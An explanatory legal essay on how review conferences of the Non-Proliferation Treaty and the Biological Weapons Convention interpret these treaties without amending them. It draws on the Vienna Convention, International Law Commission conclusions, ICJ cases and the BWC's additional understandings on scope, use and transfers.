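# Review conferences and interpretive understandings in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

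## The two treaties and their review conferences

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are the main global agreements on nuclear and biological weapons. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The parties have never amended either treaty, although the Soviet Union has since dissolved and biologists have learned to synthesize genomes. Instead, the parties to each treaty hold a review conference about every five years, where they examine how the treaty is working and try to agree on next steps. If they succeed, they adopt a final document that records what they agreed.

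### The nuclear bargain

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles and divides the treaty's parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (in the Soviet Union's place), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises in Article II never to acquire nuclear weapons and in Article III to accept safeguards. These are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

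These states get two things in return. Article IV recognises a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to share the technology. Article VI obliges every party, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The disarmament side of this bargain is much less precise than the non-proliferation side. IAEA inspectors can check whether a country's plutonium is where its government reported it, but the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out. Article VI sets no warhead numbers and no timetable beyond the phrase "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race. States can therefore argue over whether modernising an arsenal breaches the article, and they do much of this at review conferences.

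The United Nations counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan never joined. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states. Unless the parties changed that definition, India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Other parts of the text are outdated. Article V promises the non-nuclear-weapon states a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, a 1960s idea of digging canals and harbours with bombs. Governments dropped the idea long ago, but Article V was still on the review conference's agenda in 2026.

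### The biological ban

The BWC places the same obligations on every party. Each undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any it has. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

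Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines biological weapons by their purpose. It covers germs and toxins of any origin, in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Botulinum toxin shows why this was a good choice. It is among the deadliest substances known, but doctors also inject it to treat muscle spasms. A list of forbidden agents would have had to ban the medicine or permit the weapon, and it would have gone out of date as soon as a laboratory made a new agent. Under the purpose test, a clinic's supply is lawful and a stockpile with no medical use is a weapon. The test also covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972.

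Purpose is hard to observe, however. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a bomb. The BWC has no inspectors, and negotiations on a protocol that might have provided them collapsed in 2001. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the BWC also has no permanent organisation of its own. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) treats this difference as the main reason BWC review conferences matter so much. The closest the convention has to such an organisation is the Implementation Support Unit, a small UN staff in Geneva. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of the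 unit's officials and an intern.

### From one conference to a five-yearly custom

Both treaties provide for review in similar words. Article VIII(3) of the NPT called for a conference five years after the treaty took effect, to make sure the parties were living up to its provisions and "the purposes of the Preamble". A majority of parties could ask for another every five years after that. The reference to the preamble widens the agenda considerably, because the preamble mentions an end to all nuclear tests and the liquidation of stockpiles. Delegations can therefore press for these even though no article sets a date for either.

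Article XII of the BWC uses nearly the same formula but adds a requirement that the NPT lacks, that the review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Revill and colleagues, who include a former head of the convention's support unit, judge that no review conference has carried out a systematic, in-depth review of the science.

Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention required only one review conference. When the parties met for it in 1980, they disagreed over whether and when to hold a second. Pearson and Sims (2005), in *Preparing for the BTWC Sixth Review Conference in 2006*, trace what followed. The parties compromised in 1980 by allowing a majority to call a second conference between 1985 and 1990, and they did not settle on 1986 until late 1984. The 1986 conference provided for a third by 1991, and the 1991 conference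 recommended holding one at least every five years. In 2011 the parties turned that recommendation into a decision. The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027, though by August 2026 the parties had not set dates, according to CBW Events (2026), a monitoring service for chemical and biological weapons meetings.

The BWC's parties established the custom of regular review through the review conferences, without amending Article XII. At each conference they agreed to hold another, and after three or four rounds they treated regular review as settled, although some of them had resisted it in 1980. The NPT's parties decided in 1995 to hold a review conference every five years.

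### Why the parties do not amend

Both treaties allow amendment. Under the NPT, any party can propose an amendment to the three depositary governments (the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, which keep the treaty's records), and they circulate it to all parties. If a third of the parties ask, the depositaries must convene a conference to consider it. Article VIII(2) requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the amendment was circulated. States must then ratify the amendment under their own constitutions to be bound by it; in the United States, that takes two-thirds of the Senate. The amendment enters into force once a majority of parties has ratified it, again including all five nuclear-weapon states and all those Board members, but it binds only the states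 that have ratified it.

The Board has 35 seats, and eleven of them went to newly elected members in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025), so the list of states with a veto over amendments depends on the date. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists India and Pakistan as members of the 2025–26 Board, but neither has a veto because neither is an NPT party. Each of the other 33 members, which include the five nuclear-weapon states, can block an amendment by voting against it or, if it is approved, by failing to ratify it.

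The amendment procedure in Article XI of the BWC is much simpler. Any party may propose an amendment, and once a majority of parties has accepted it, it takes effect for those parties. Every other party stays under the old text until it accepts the amendment.

| Step | NPT (191 parties) | BWC (189 parties) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties needed to force an amendment conference | 64 | no such step |
| Approvals needed | 96, including all 33 with a veto | no separate vote |
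| Ratifications or acceptances needed | 96, including the same 33 | 95 |
| Parties that could still be under the old text on the day the amendment takes effect | up to 95 | up to 94 |

Amending the NPT is difficult because 33 governments, several of them rivals, would all have to approve the change and then get it through their own legislatures. The BWC has a lower threshold, but its amendments bind only the parties that accept them. If 100 parties accepted an amendment that introduced inspections, the other 89 would remain under the 1972 convention, and they would probably include the states that the 100 most wanted to inspect.

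On paper, a review conference text is harder to adopt than a treaty amendment. Review conferences work by consensus, meaning that they adopt a text without a vote because no state formally objects. The rules of both treaties' conferences allow a vote as a last resort, but the parties seek consensus first. Any one of 191 governments can therefore block an NPT text, while only 33 could single-handedly block an amendment. The parties still prefer review conferences because a consensus text applies to every party from the day of adoption, without ratification and without leaving some parties under the old rules and others under the new. Governments also commit to less. Much of what conferences adopt is political commitment, which other states expect a government to keep but which creates no legal obligation, and the legal weight of the rest is open to dispute.

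### One conference from start to finish

Preparing for a review conference takes up most of the years between one conference and the next. For the NPT, a Preparatory Committee open to all parties meets for about ten days in each of the three years before the conference. Before the 2026 conference, it met between July 2023 and May 2025. This cycle was short because the pandemic had pushed the 2020 conference to 2022 and the parties cut the next interval to four years. The committee agreed on the agenda, the draft rules, the venue and the committee chairs, but not on the recommendations on substance that it was also supposed to try for.

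The conference opened in New York in spring 2026 and lasted four weeks. Delegates elect a president and 34 vice-presidents, then hold a general debate in which governments state their positions. Three Main Committees do the detailed work. *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, sets out how they divide the treaty. The first committee covers disarmament and assurances that nuclear-armed states will not attack those without nuclear weapons. The second covers safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the third covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Each can set up smaller subsidiary bodies for particular disputes. A Drafting Committee edits the texts but cannot change their substance.

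The president has to produce one document that nobody will block. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, president of the 2026 NPT conference, issued four drafts, and the disarmament section had become milder by the last. The first draft criticised the modernisation and expansion of arsenals and raised the idea of a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but the fourth did neither. Viet still saw no prospect of agreement and did not put the text forward for adoption, so the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on reform of the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it. The president concluded that there was no consensus, and the proposal failed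 without a vote.

BWC conferences are smaller and usually last three weeks, in Geneva. Preparation used to consist of a few days on procedure. In 2016 the parties added a five-day session on substance, and by that August, three months before the conference, governments had submitted 39 working papers. Since 1991 the chair of the preparations has normally become president of the conference. A single Committee of the Whole reviews the convention article by article, while the president may ask individual delegates, known as friends of the president, to seek agreement on a particular difficult issue. Masood Khan of Pakistan, president in 2006, had delegates work on several issues in parallel, so that when one stalled the conference could switch to another.

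A final document can assess how well the parties have carried out their obligations since the last conference and set out what they intend to do before the next. The NPT's parties made both part of the job in 1995, when they agreed that conferences "should look forward as well as back", in the words of NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*. Looking back tends to cause more disagreement, because promises are easier to word vaguely, while an honest assessment may have to name a violator that is present and has the same power to object as every other party.

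In the BWC, the document covers the two directions in separate parts. The article-by-article declaration contains the additional understandings, which are statements that interpret a provision or explain how to implement it. A second part contains decisions and recommendations. It began as a stopgap in 2002, when the parties could not agree on the article-by-article review and adopted only a work plan, and it has been included ever since. In 2022, for example, the parties used it to schedule three-day annual meetings through 2026. The Implementation Support Unit also depends on these decisions. It closes if the parties fail to renew its mandate, whereas the IAEA continues to operate whatever happens at an NPT conference.

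When BWC review conferences succeed, they add to the body of agreed texts. Pearson and Sims report that the early declarations grew from five pages in 1980 to ten in 1986 and fifteen in 1991, when there was also a 23-page annex. The convention they interpret still has the fifteen short articles it had in 1972. How far can review conferences keep a treaty up to date without changing its text?

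## What a conference text can and cannot do in law

A review conference can settle what a treaty's words mean, but it cannot change them. Final documents mix three kinds of text, usually without labelling them. In an agreed interpretation, all the parties state how they read a provision, as the BWC's parties did in 1991 when they specified that the ban covers agents harmful to animals and plants as well as to humans. A political commitment is a promise about what governments will do, such as a pledge to report on their arsenals, and does not change the treaty's meaning. An attempted change is text that would add or remove an obligation. If a BWC conference resolved that international inspectors could enter any party's laboratories, no government would have to let them in, because the convention has no provision for inspectors and the parties would not have followed the amendment procedure.

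### The rule in the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31(1), an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account two kinds of later evidence. Subparagraph (a) covers any later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty. Subparagraph (b) covers later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning.

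The International Law Commission (2022), a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, explained how this rule works in thirteen conclusions, which it adopted in 2018 and later published with a commentary. A subsequent agreement requires a common act, such as a resolution or an exchange of letters. Subsequent practice builds up from the parties' conduct, and a party can accept it by staying silent. Chile, for example, had openly exercised jurisdiction over islands whose ownership depended on an 1881 treaty with Argentina, and the arbitrators in the Beagle Channel case of 1977 held that Argentina's silence tended to confirm Chile's reading of the treaty. Silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and courts do not readily find that they do. If only some of the parties follow a practice, an interpreter may use it as supplementary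 evidence under Article 32 but does not have to.

The NPT is a year older than the Vienna Convention, and the United States and France never joined the Convention. Neither fact makes much difference, because international courts treat the Convention's rules on interpretation, Articles 31 and 32, as customary law, which applies between all states and to earlier treaties.

An interpreter must take a subsequent agreement into account but does not have to follow it. The International Law Commission calls such agreements an "authentic" means of interpretation because they are direct evidence of what the parties think they agreed to, but it does not rank them above the text or the treaty's purpose. An interpreter weighs all of these together. A treaty can make its parties' joint interpretations binding, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did for investment tribunals, but the NPT and the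 BWC have no such clause.

### Where interpretation stops

The parties to the NPT or the BWC cannot simply change their treaty at a conference, even if all of them agree. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets parties amend a treaty by agreement, and the agreement need not take the same form as the treaty. But the NPT and the BWC each lay down a procedure that ends with individual states ratifying or accepting the change. Under Conclusion 7, parties that reach a later agreement are presumed to intend to interpret their treaty, not to amend or modify it. Their agreement may narrow or widen the range of possible readings, or settle how much discretion each government has.

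The presumption protects a conference text from the charge that it is an unlawful amendment, and it protects governments from finding that they took on a new obligation by joining a consensus. In a doubtful case, a court will look for a reading of the conference text that is consistent with the treaty.

Governments have argued about this limit since they negotiated the Vienna Convention. Article 38 of the Commission's 1966 draft would have allowed subsequent practice to modify a treaty. Governments deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Some voted for deletion because informal changes could cause problems under their own constitutions. Many scholars maintain that customary law allows such modification anyway. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has never expressly found that subsequent practice modified a treaty, but it has declined to rule out the possibility.

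The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in accepting that state practice can amend a treaty. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life but makes an exception for the death penalty. By 2010 all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the penalty in all circumstances, and states were consistently observing a moratorium. The court found this "strongly indicative that Article 2 has been amended". The appeals body of the World Trade Organization, by contrast, rejects any interpretation that would modify an obligation. The International Law Commission concluded that much depends on the treaty, and that states and courts have not generally recognised modification by practice. It also concluded that the objection to bypassing a treaty's own amendment procedure has grown stronger.

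The parties have a lot of room to interpret a treaty, as long as they do not modify it. The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, a 2014 progress report, records that Georg Nolte, who led the work, proposed a conclusion stating that the scope for interpretation by the parties "may be wide". The final conclusions omit that sentence, but the commentary keeps the idea and adds that an agreed interpretation may even go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

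How far a treaty term's meaning can change over time depends partly on the kind of term. Under Conclusion 8, later agreements and practice can help show whether the parties meant a term's meaning to evolve. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River for purposes of "comercio". In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that this right covers carrying tourists, because "comercio" is a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration and the parties must have expected its meaning to develop. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, held that "bodily injury" in a 1929 airline convention does not cover purely mental harm, since most parties had always read it that way.

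The two weapons treaties contain both kinds of term. Article I of the BWC refers to "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", a phrase at least as generic as "comercio". A conference can confirm that it includes organisms with synthetic genomes without stretching its meaning. The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, by contrast, depends on a fixed date, and India does not qualify under any reading of it. A conference that declared India a nuclear-weapon state would be trying to amend the treaty, however many governments agreed.

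### When a consensus is an agreement

According to Conclusion 10, an agreement under Article 31(3) need not be legally binding, but the parties must share an understanding, know that they share it and accept it. Two governments that read a clause the same way without knowing each other's view do not have such an agreement.

Conclusion 11 applies this to conferences of the parties. A decision counts as a subsequent agreement to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" on interpretation, regardless of its form or how they adopted it. In its commentary, the International Law Commission names the BWC and NPT review conferences as examples, but it gives much more attention to the BWC, its main example. It observes that BWC parties have regularly adopted, by consensus, additional understandings that define and elaborate the convention's provisions. The 1991 statement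 on plants and animals is the first specific decision it cites to support treating such texts as subsequent agreements. For the NPT, it notes that the parties review the treaty article by article and "formulate conclusions and recommendations on follow-on actions". It also cites the scholar Daniel Joyner, who thinks NPT decisions can be subsequent agreements, but it does not identify any that are.

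Even in the BWC, a text labelled an "additional understanding" does not necessarily interpret the convention. The Implementation Support Unit's definition of the term, which the commentary quotes, also includes "instructions, guidelines or recommendations" on how to implement a provision, and many of these are only suggestions. The parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, once agreed on a list of ways to pay for testing cigarettes, including special taxes and licence fees. At most, they implicitly agreed that the convention permits each option, not that it requires any of them.

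Consensus means only that nobody formally objected, so it does not prove that the parties agree on the substance. The UN's Legal Counsel advised in 2002 that a government may join a consensus while stating that it does not accept all or part of the text. The advice followed a meeting on the biodiversity convention at which the president had declared a decision adopted over Australia's formal objection. Because Australia objected, the decision was not an agreement of all the parties on what their treaty meant, whether or not its adoption was procedurally valid.

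A government can also limit what it agrees to. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires three-fourths of certain parties to accept an amendment before it takes effect, but the wording left unclear whether to count the parties at the time of adoption or the current, larger number. In 2011 the parties decided by consensus to count those at the time of adoption, after debating whether this required a formal amendment. Japan stated on record that it preferred the current number, which was also the UN lawyers' approach, and that it accepted the other reading "only in this particular instance". The decision holds for the amendment in question, but it is weak evidence of how Japan reads the clause in general.

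If governments apply the treaty in conflicting ways after a conference, this may indicate that they never regarded its decision as an interpretation. Once the parties have agreed on an interpretation, they can replace it together, but one party cannot cancel it by changing its mind, because good faith protects the expectations of the others.

Conclusion 13 deals with committees of independent experts, such as those that monitor human rights treaties. Their members do not take instructions from governments, so their statements cannot themselves be agreements between the parties. The UN's Human Rights Committee once drafted a claim that its body of decisions, or governments' acquiescence in them, counted as subsequent practice, but dropped it after several governments criticised it. A committee's reading can still lead to an agreement if the parties take it up, but under Conclusion 13 nobody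 may presume that a silent government has accepted it. Courts may also give such a reading "great weight" even without an agreement, as the International Court of Justice did with the Human Rights Committee's in 2010. Neither the NPT nor the BWC created a committee of this kind, so individual governments interpret the treaties themselves between conferences.

### What the International Court of Justice has done with such texts

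In 2010 Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice over a programme that killed whales in the Antarctic under scientific research permits. Australia, with New Zealand intervening, relied partly on International Whaling Commission resolutions urging non-lethal methods. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court held that such recommendations are not binding, but that those adopted by consensus or a unanimous vote "may be relevant for the interpretation" of the whaling convention. Many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, so the Court refused to treat them as subsequent agreements or as practice establishing agreement. The resolutions Japan had supported called on governments only to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, and did not limit killing whales to a last resort.

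The Court held that Japan should still have given "due regard" to the recommendations because it had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission. Japan lost the case mainly because the programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. A government can thus prevent a resolution from becoming an agreed interpretation by voting against it. If it joins a consensus on a text, it may have to show that it at least considered the recommendations.

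The Court gave conference texts much more weight in its climate opinion of July 2025. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the judges treated decisions that the parties adopted at conferences in 2021 and 2023 as subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a), and took 1.5°C as the primary goal. Beccar Varela (2026), another law firm, reports that the Court set the same condition as Conclusion 11, that a decision must express agreement in substance on interpretation. The opinion was unanimous (IISD, *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, 2025). It is the best evidence so far that consensus texts can change how a court reads a treaty's requirements, although in this case both figures were already in the treaty and the decisions only helped establish which was primary.

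The International Court of Justice went further than the NPT's wording on nuclear disarmament without needing a conference text to do so. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), added a finding on Article VI of the NPT, which calls for negotiations in good faith and so seems to require only that states try. The Court unanimously read the article as requiring a result: states must "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

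Disarmament campaigners rely heavily on this finding. Reaching Critical Will's factsheet *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* presents it as an obligation on every state that possesses nuclear weapons. But no government can conclude a negotiation alone, so a duty to reach a result would put a government in breach whenever another refused to sign. A more modest reading, which avoids this problem, is that a state breaches Article VI if it negotiates, or declines to negotiate, in a way that cannot lead to disarmament. The opinion does not bind governments, and the Court has not applied the duty to any particular state. In 2016 it dismissed a case that the Marshall Islands had brought against the United Kingdom over Article VI, on the ground that the two had no legal dispute when the case began.

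### A test, and three texts

These rules provide four tests for any conference paragraph. If the parties did not all agree in substance, the paragraph is not an agreed interpretation. If they agreed but the paragraph concerns future conduct rather than the treaty's meaning, it is a political commitment. Wording that only urges action ("encourages", "calls upon") reduces the paragraph's weight, because under Conclusion 9 weight depends on clarity and specificity. If the treaty's words cannot support the interpretation, the paragraph is an attempted amendment.

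| | BWC statement that use is prohibited (1996) | NPT "unequivocal undertaking" (2000) | NPT draft final document (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did all parties agree in substance? | Yes | Yes, when they adopted it | No |
| Is it about meaning? | Yes | Partly | In places |
| Is the wording firm? | Yes | Firm on the goal, with no date | Milder on disarmament by the last draft |
| Can the treaty's words bear it? | Yes, with help from its purpose | Yes | Does not arise |
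| Result | Agreed interpretation | Political commitment with some interpretive weight | No agreement to apply |

Article I of the BWC forbids acquiring or keeping biological weapons, but neither it nor the convention's title mentions using them. In 1996 the review conference declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". This statement forbids almost nothing that Article I did not already forbid, because nobody can use a weapon without having it first. Even a government that seized another country's anthrax and released it the same afternoon would have acquired it. The statement also matches the preamble's aim of excluding the possibility of use. The drafters' choice to leave out the word "use" could support the view that the conference added a prohibition, but that argument is weaker.

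The claim that all the parties agreed is weaker, because some do not send delegations to Geneva. Their agreement has to be inferred from silence, which counts only if they had reason to react. A formal declaration on the convention's central article gave them good reason, and no party has disowned the statement, although later conferences have repeated it.

The 2000 text is harder to classify. In a list of practical steps to implement Article VI, the five nuclear-weapon states gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals. An undertaking is a promise about conduct, and a list of practical steps resembles the tobacco convention's list of options. But Article 31(3)(a) also covers agreements on the application of a treaty, and the undertaking expressly links elimination to the obligation in Article VI. A government that joined in it could hardly maintain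 that Article VI requires only smaller arsenals. The undertaking is therefore good evidence of the goal of Article VI, and it agrees with the Court's 1996 opinion. It is not evidence of any required numbers or dates, because it contains none. A nuclear-weapon state that later repudiated it would weaken it politically but could not, on its own, change what the text shows about the parties' understanding in 2000.

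The 2026 draft fails on the first question, since the president never put it forward for adoption. It must have had paragraphs that no government opposed, and according to a 2014 report to the International Law Commission, disagreement prevents agreement only on the points in dispute. Even so, a boundary case between Botswana and Namibia suggests that a lawyer could not cite those paragraphs as an agreed reading of the treaty. The two governments had appointed a joint team of experts, and one government did not react to the team's findings. In 1999 the International Court of Justice refused to infer agreement from this, because both governments had regarded the experts' work as preparation for a later political decision. Delegates at a review conference treat a president's draft in the same way, and may tolerate a paragraph they dislike while they wait to see the whole package.

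### Do diplomats bypass parliaments?

A legislature that ratifies a treaty approves a particular text. If diplomats can later agree by consensus on what the text means, without a legislative vote, they can expand a country's obligations beyond what its legislature approved. An American president needs the Senate's consent to amend the NPT but not to join a consensus at a review conference in New York. The International Law Commission says this concern has become more relevant since governments raised it at the Vienna conference in the 1960s.

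The usual reply is that an interpretation only specifies what the legislature already ratified. A parliament that approved a ban on biological agents "whatever their origin" approved its application to agents that did not yet exist, and it also approved the clause providing for review conferences. Some judges also point to the difficulty of amending treaties. In a 2009 case on the international child abduction convention, a New Zealand appeal judge called revising the text "simply impracticable" with so many parties and said the convention could keep up with social change only through interpretation. This difficulty explains why governments want the power to reinterpret treaties, but it cannot by itself make bypassing the amendment procedure legitimate.

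Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has tried to distinguish developing a treaty from amending it. In 1999 the German government joined its allies in adopting a new strategic concept for NATO, which extended the alliance's role to crises outside its members' territory. An opposition party complained that this changed the North Atlantic Treaty without parliament's consent. In 2001 the court rejected the complaint because it found that the concept developed the treaty without amending it, but it also held that a government would violate parliament's rights if it went beyond the programme that parliament had approved. Whether a government has done so is the fourth question of the test, and in Germany a domestic court can enforce that limit.

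The reply is therefore convincing for the BWC's statement on use, which adds almost nothing to what legislatures ratified. It is less convincing where governments take many small steps, each defensible as a reading of the one before, and end up far from the original text. The climate opinion will make some legislatures more alert to this risk, since no parliament had to ratify the conference decisions on which the judges relied. The risk is smaller in the two weapons treaties because any government that expects domestic opposition can block a text or insist on weaker verbs. Governments more often choose weaker verbs, which give later interpreters less to rely on.

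## Additional understandings under the Biological Weapons Convention

The parties to the BWC have kept their 1972 text usable by agreeing at successive review conferences on what it covers. They call the results additional understandings or additional agreements. Under the Implementation Support Unit's definition, which Revill and colleagues reproduce, an additional understanding either "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision, or gives instructions, guidelines or recommendations on how governments should implement it.

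In the 1991 declaration, the parties agreed that the convention covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", so a government could not claim that a pathogen it engineered for a weapon fell outside the ban. They also noted the importance of teaching the ban in medical and military courses, but a government that ignores this passage breaks no rule.

### How the texts build up

Delegates start from the wording of the previous declaration. A working text from the 2011 BWC Review Conference sets out the 2006 wording and marks the paragraphs that some government wanted to change. The Committee of the Whole then went through the articles in ten meetings, and two facilitators, from Hungary and Indonesia, tried to settle the remaining disagreements. A paragraph that nobody challenges carries over. A government that wants to remove one has to say so in front of the others and win their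 agreement, which makes earlier gains hard to undo as long as the conference adopts a declaration. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the convention whom Revill and colleagues quote, calls this a "cumulative process" that fleshes out the text.

Before each review conference, the secretariat compiles the additional understandings reached at earlier ones. The United Nations' *Background information document showing the additional understandings and agreements* (2006) was 18 pages long, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Additional understandings and agreements reached by previous Review Conferences* (2011) was 22. But VERTIC's *Background documents*, a reading list from a London research group on treaty verification, warns that the unit's overview is only a guide and that the declarations themselves are authoritative. To find the agreed interpretation of an article, readers therefore have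 to compare seven declarations, from 1980 to 2016, and decide whether a sentence that later conferences dropped still applies.

### Article I and new biology

In 1980 the parties said only that Article I had "proved sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent science. Their later statements were more specific, as *The Resumed Fifth BTWC Review Conference* (Pearson and Sims, 2002) shows by setting the versions up to 1996 side by side.

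| Conference | Agents and toxins covered | Fields of science named |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | no new wording | none |
| 1986 | "natural or artificially created" | microbiology, genetic engineering, biotechnology |
| 1991 | adds "or altered", and harm to animals and plants | the same three |
| 1996 | adds "as well as their components" | adds molecular biology and genome studies |
| 2006 | puts the earlier additions into one sentence | all life sciences and other relevant fields |

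Each addition removed a possible argument that something fell outside the Convention. The word "altered" clearly covers a natural strain of anthrax that a laboratory has made resistant to antibiotics, which is not quite natural or artificial. Before the parties added "components" in 1996, a government might have argued that a fragment of a viral genome was not an "agent" because it cannot infect anyone. Laboratories can still keep such fragments for research, because the purpose test applies to components as it does to whole organisms.

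In 2006 the parties replaced the list of sciences with a general formula, which does not go out of date. Pearson and Sims had recommended dropping the list because adding one topic at a time could mislead readers about the fields not yet on it. In August 2026 the chair of a BWC working group pointed to reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Such viruses need no new understanding, since the parties have understood Article I to cover "artificially created" agents since 1986.

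General wording is less useful in borderline cases. A synthetic molecule that acts on the nervous system, for example, is not a germ, and a lawyer could dispute whether it is a toxin. Pearson and Sims also wanted a sentence naming prions, proteins and bioregulators (molecules the body uses to control its own functions), but the 2011 declaration names none of them.

One reason for the lack of detail is that the conferences have never reviewed the science in depth. In 2001, the year scientists published the first drafts of the human genome, delegates provisionally agreed two paragraphs on scope and science that were identical to those of 1996, which Pearson and Sims found surprising. For the 2011 conference, the secretariat compiled a science paper from submissions by governments and international organisations, and the committee had to cover every article in the same ten meetings. The parties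 did put science on the agenda of their annual meetings for 2012 to 2015. The understandings have no obvious legal gaps, but a declaration that Article I applies to "all" developments does not identify which of them make weapons easier to build or violations harder to detect.

Since 1991 the parties have held that open-air experiments with harmful agents are inconsistent with Article I if the experiments have no peaceful justification. They did not adopt a 2001 draft that would have ruled out open-air releases of anything harmful to humans, whatever the reason. Pearson and Sims thought the draft too restrictive. It would also have been hard to defend as an interpretation of Article I, whose prohibition depends on purpose.

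### Does the convention ban use?

Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the drafters left to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol bans "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it applies only in war, and many governments joined it with a reservation that allowed them to retaliate in kind.

In 1996 Iran formally proposed adding the word "use" to the convention's title and to Article I. The BWC Review Conference's committee report, *Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Convention* (1996), lists the proposal as its own agenda item. The parties did not amend the text, but they included a prohibition on use in four places in their declaration, published in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996). It appears twice in the opening statement of principles and once each under Articles I and IV. The Article I version covers use "in any way and under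 any circumstances" that is not consistent with peaceful purposes.

There is a reasonable case for Iran's amendment. A judge or an army officer who reads only the convention will find no ban on use. If they compare it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists use among the forbidden acts, they may conclude that the omission was deliberate. The word "effectively", which the parties put before "a violation of Article I", sounds like a hedge. Unlike an amendment, an understanding also has to get through a review conference every five years. When the 2001 conference broke off, delegates had not agreed on three paragraphs under Article I, including the one on use, and the parties never adopted the draft.

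However, the amendment would add very little to what the Convention already covers, because use requires possession. The case is harder when possession starts out lawful. Suppose a government keeps anthrax to test vaccines, then orders its release over one of its own towns in peacetime. The Geneva Protocol does not apply, since there is no war. But once the government intends to use the anthrax as a weapon, it no longer has the peaceful justification that Article I requires for retaining it.

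Amending Article I to add the word "use" could do harm. If 95 parties accepted the amendment, the other 94 would remain bound by the old text, and one of them could argue that the amendment was needed only because the old text permits use. The understanding that the Convention already prohibits use avoids this problem because it covers every party.

The failure to agree in 2001 probably reflected a dispute over how much to spell out, rather than doubt that the convention prohibits use. The disputed paragraph included new words, such as "including within their own territory", and delegates had already agreed on two other statements of the prohibition in the same draft. The parties repeated the prohibition in 2006 and 2011. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) also describes reservations about retaliation as "totally incompatible" with the ban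 and condemns hostile use "by anyone at any time". NTI likewise describes use as a violation, based on the 1996 declaration.

The understanding is a better tool than Iran's amendment, mainly because it already has support in Article I. The amendment would be worth the risk only if nearly every party accepted it at about the same time, and nothing in the convention requires them to do so.

### Transfers, national laws and emergency help

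Article III bans the transfer of biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", but its clause on helping others make them mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. A government that trained a terrorist cell might try to argue that this clause did not apply. The 1991 BWC Review Conference affirmed that the article is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient "at international, national or subnational levels".

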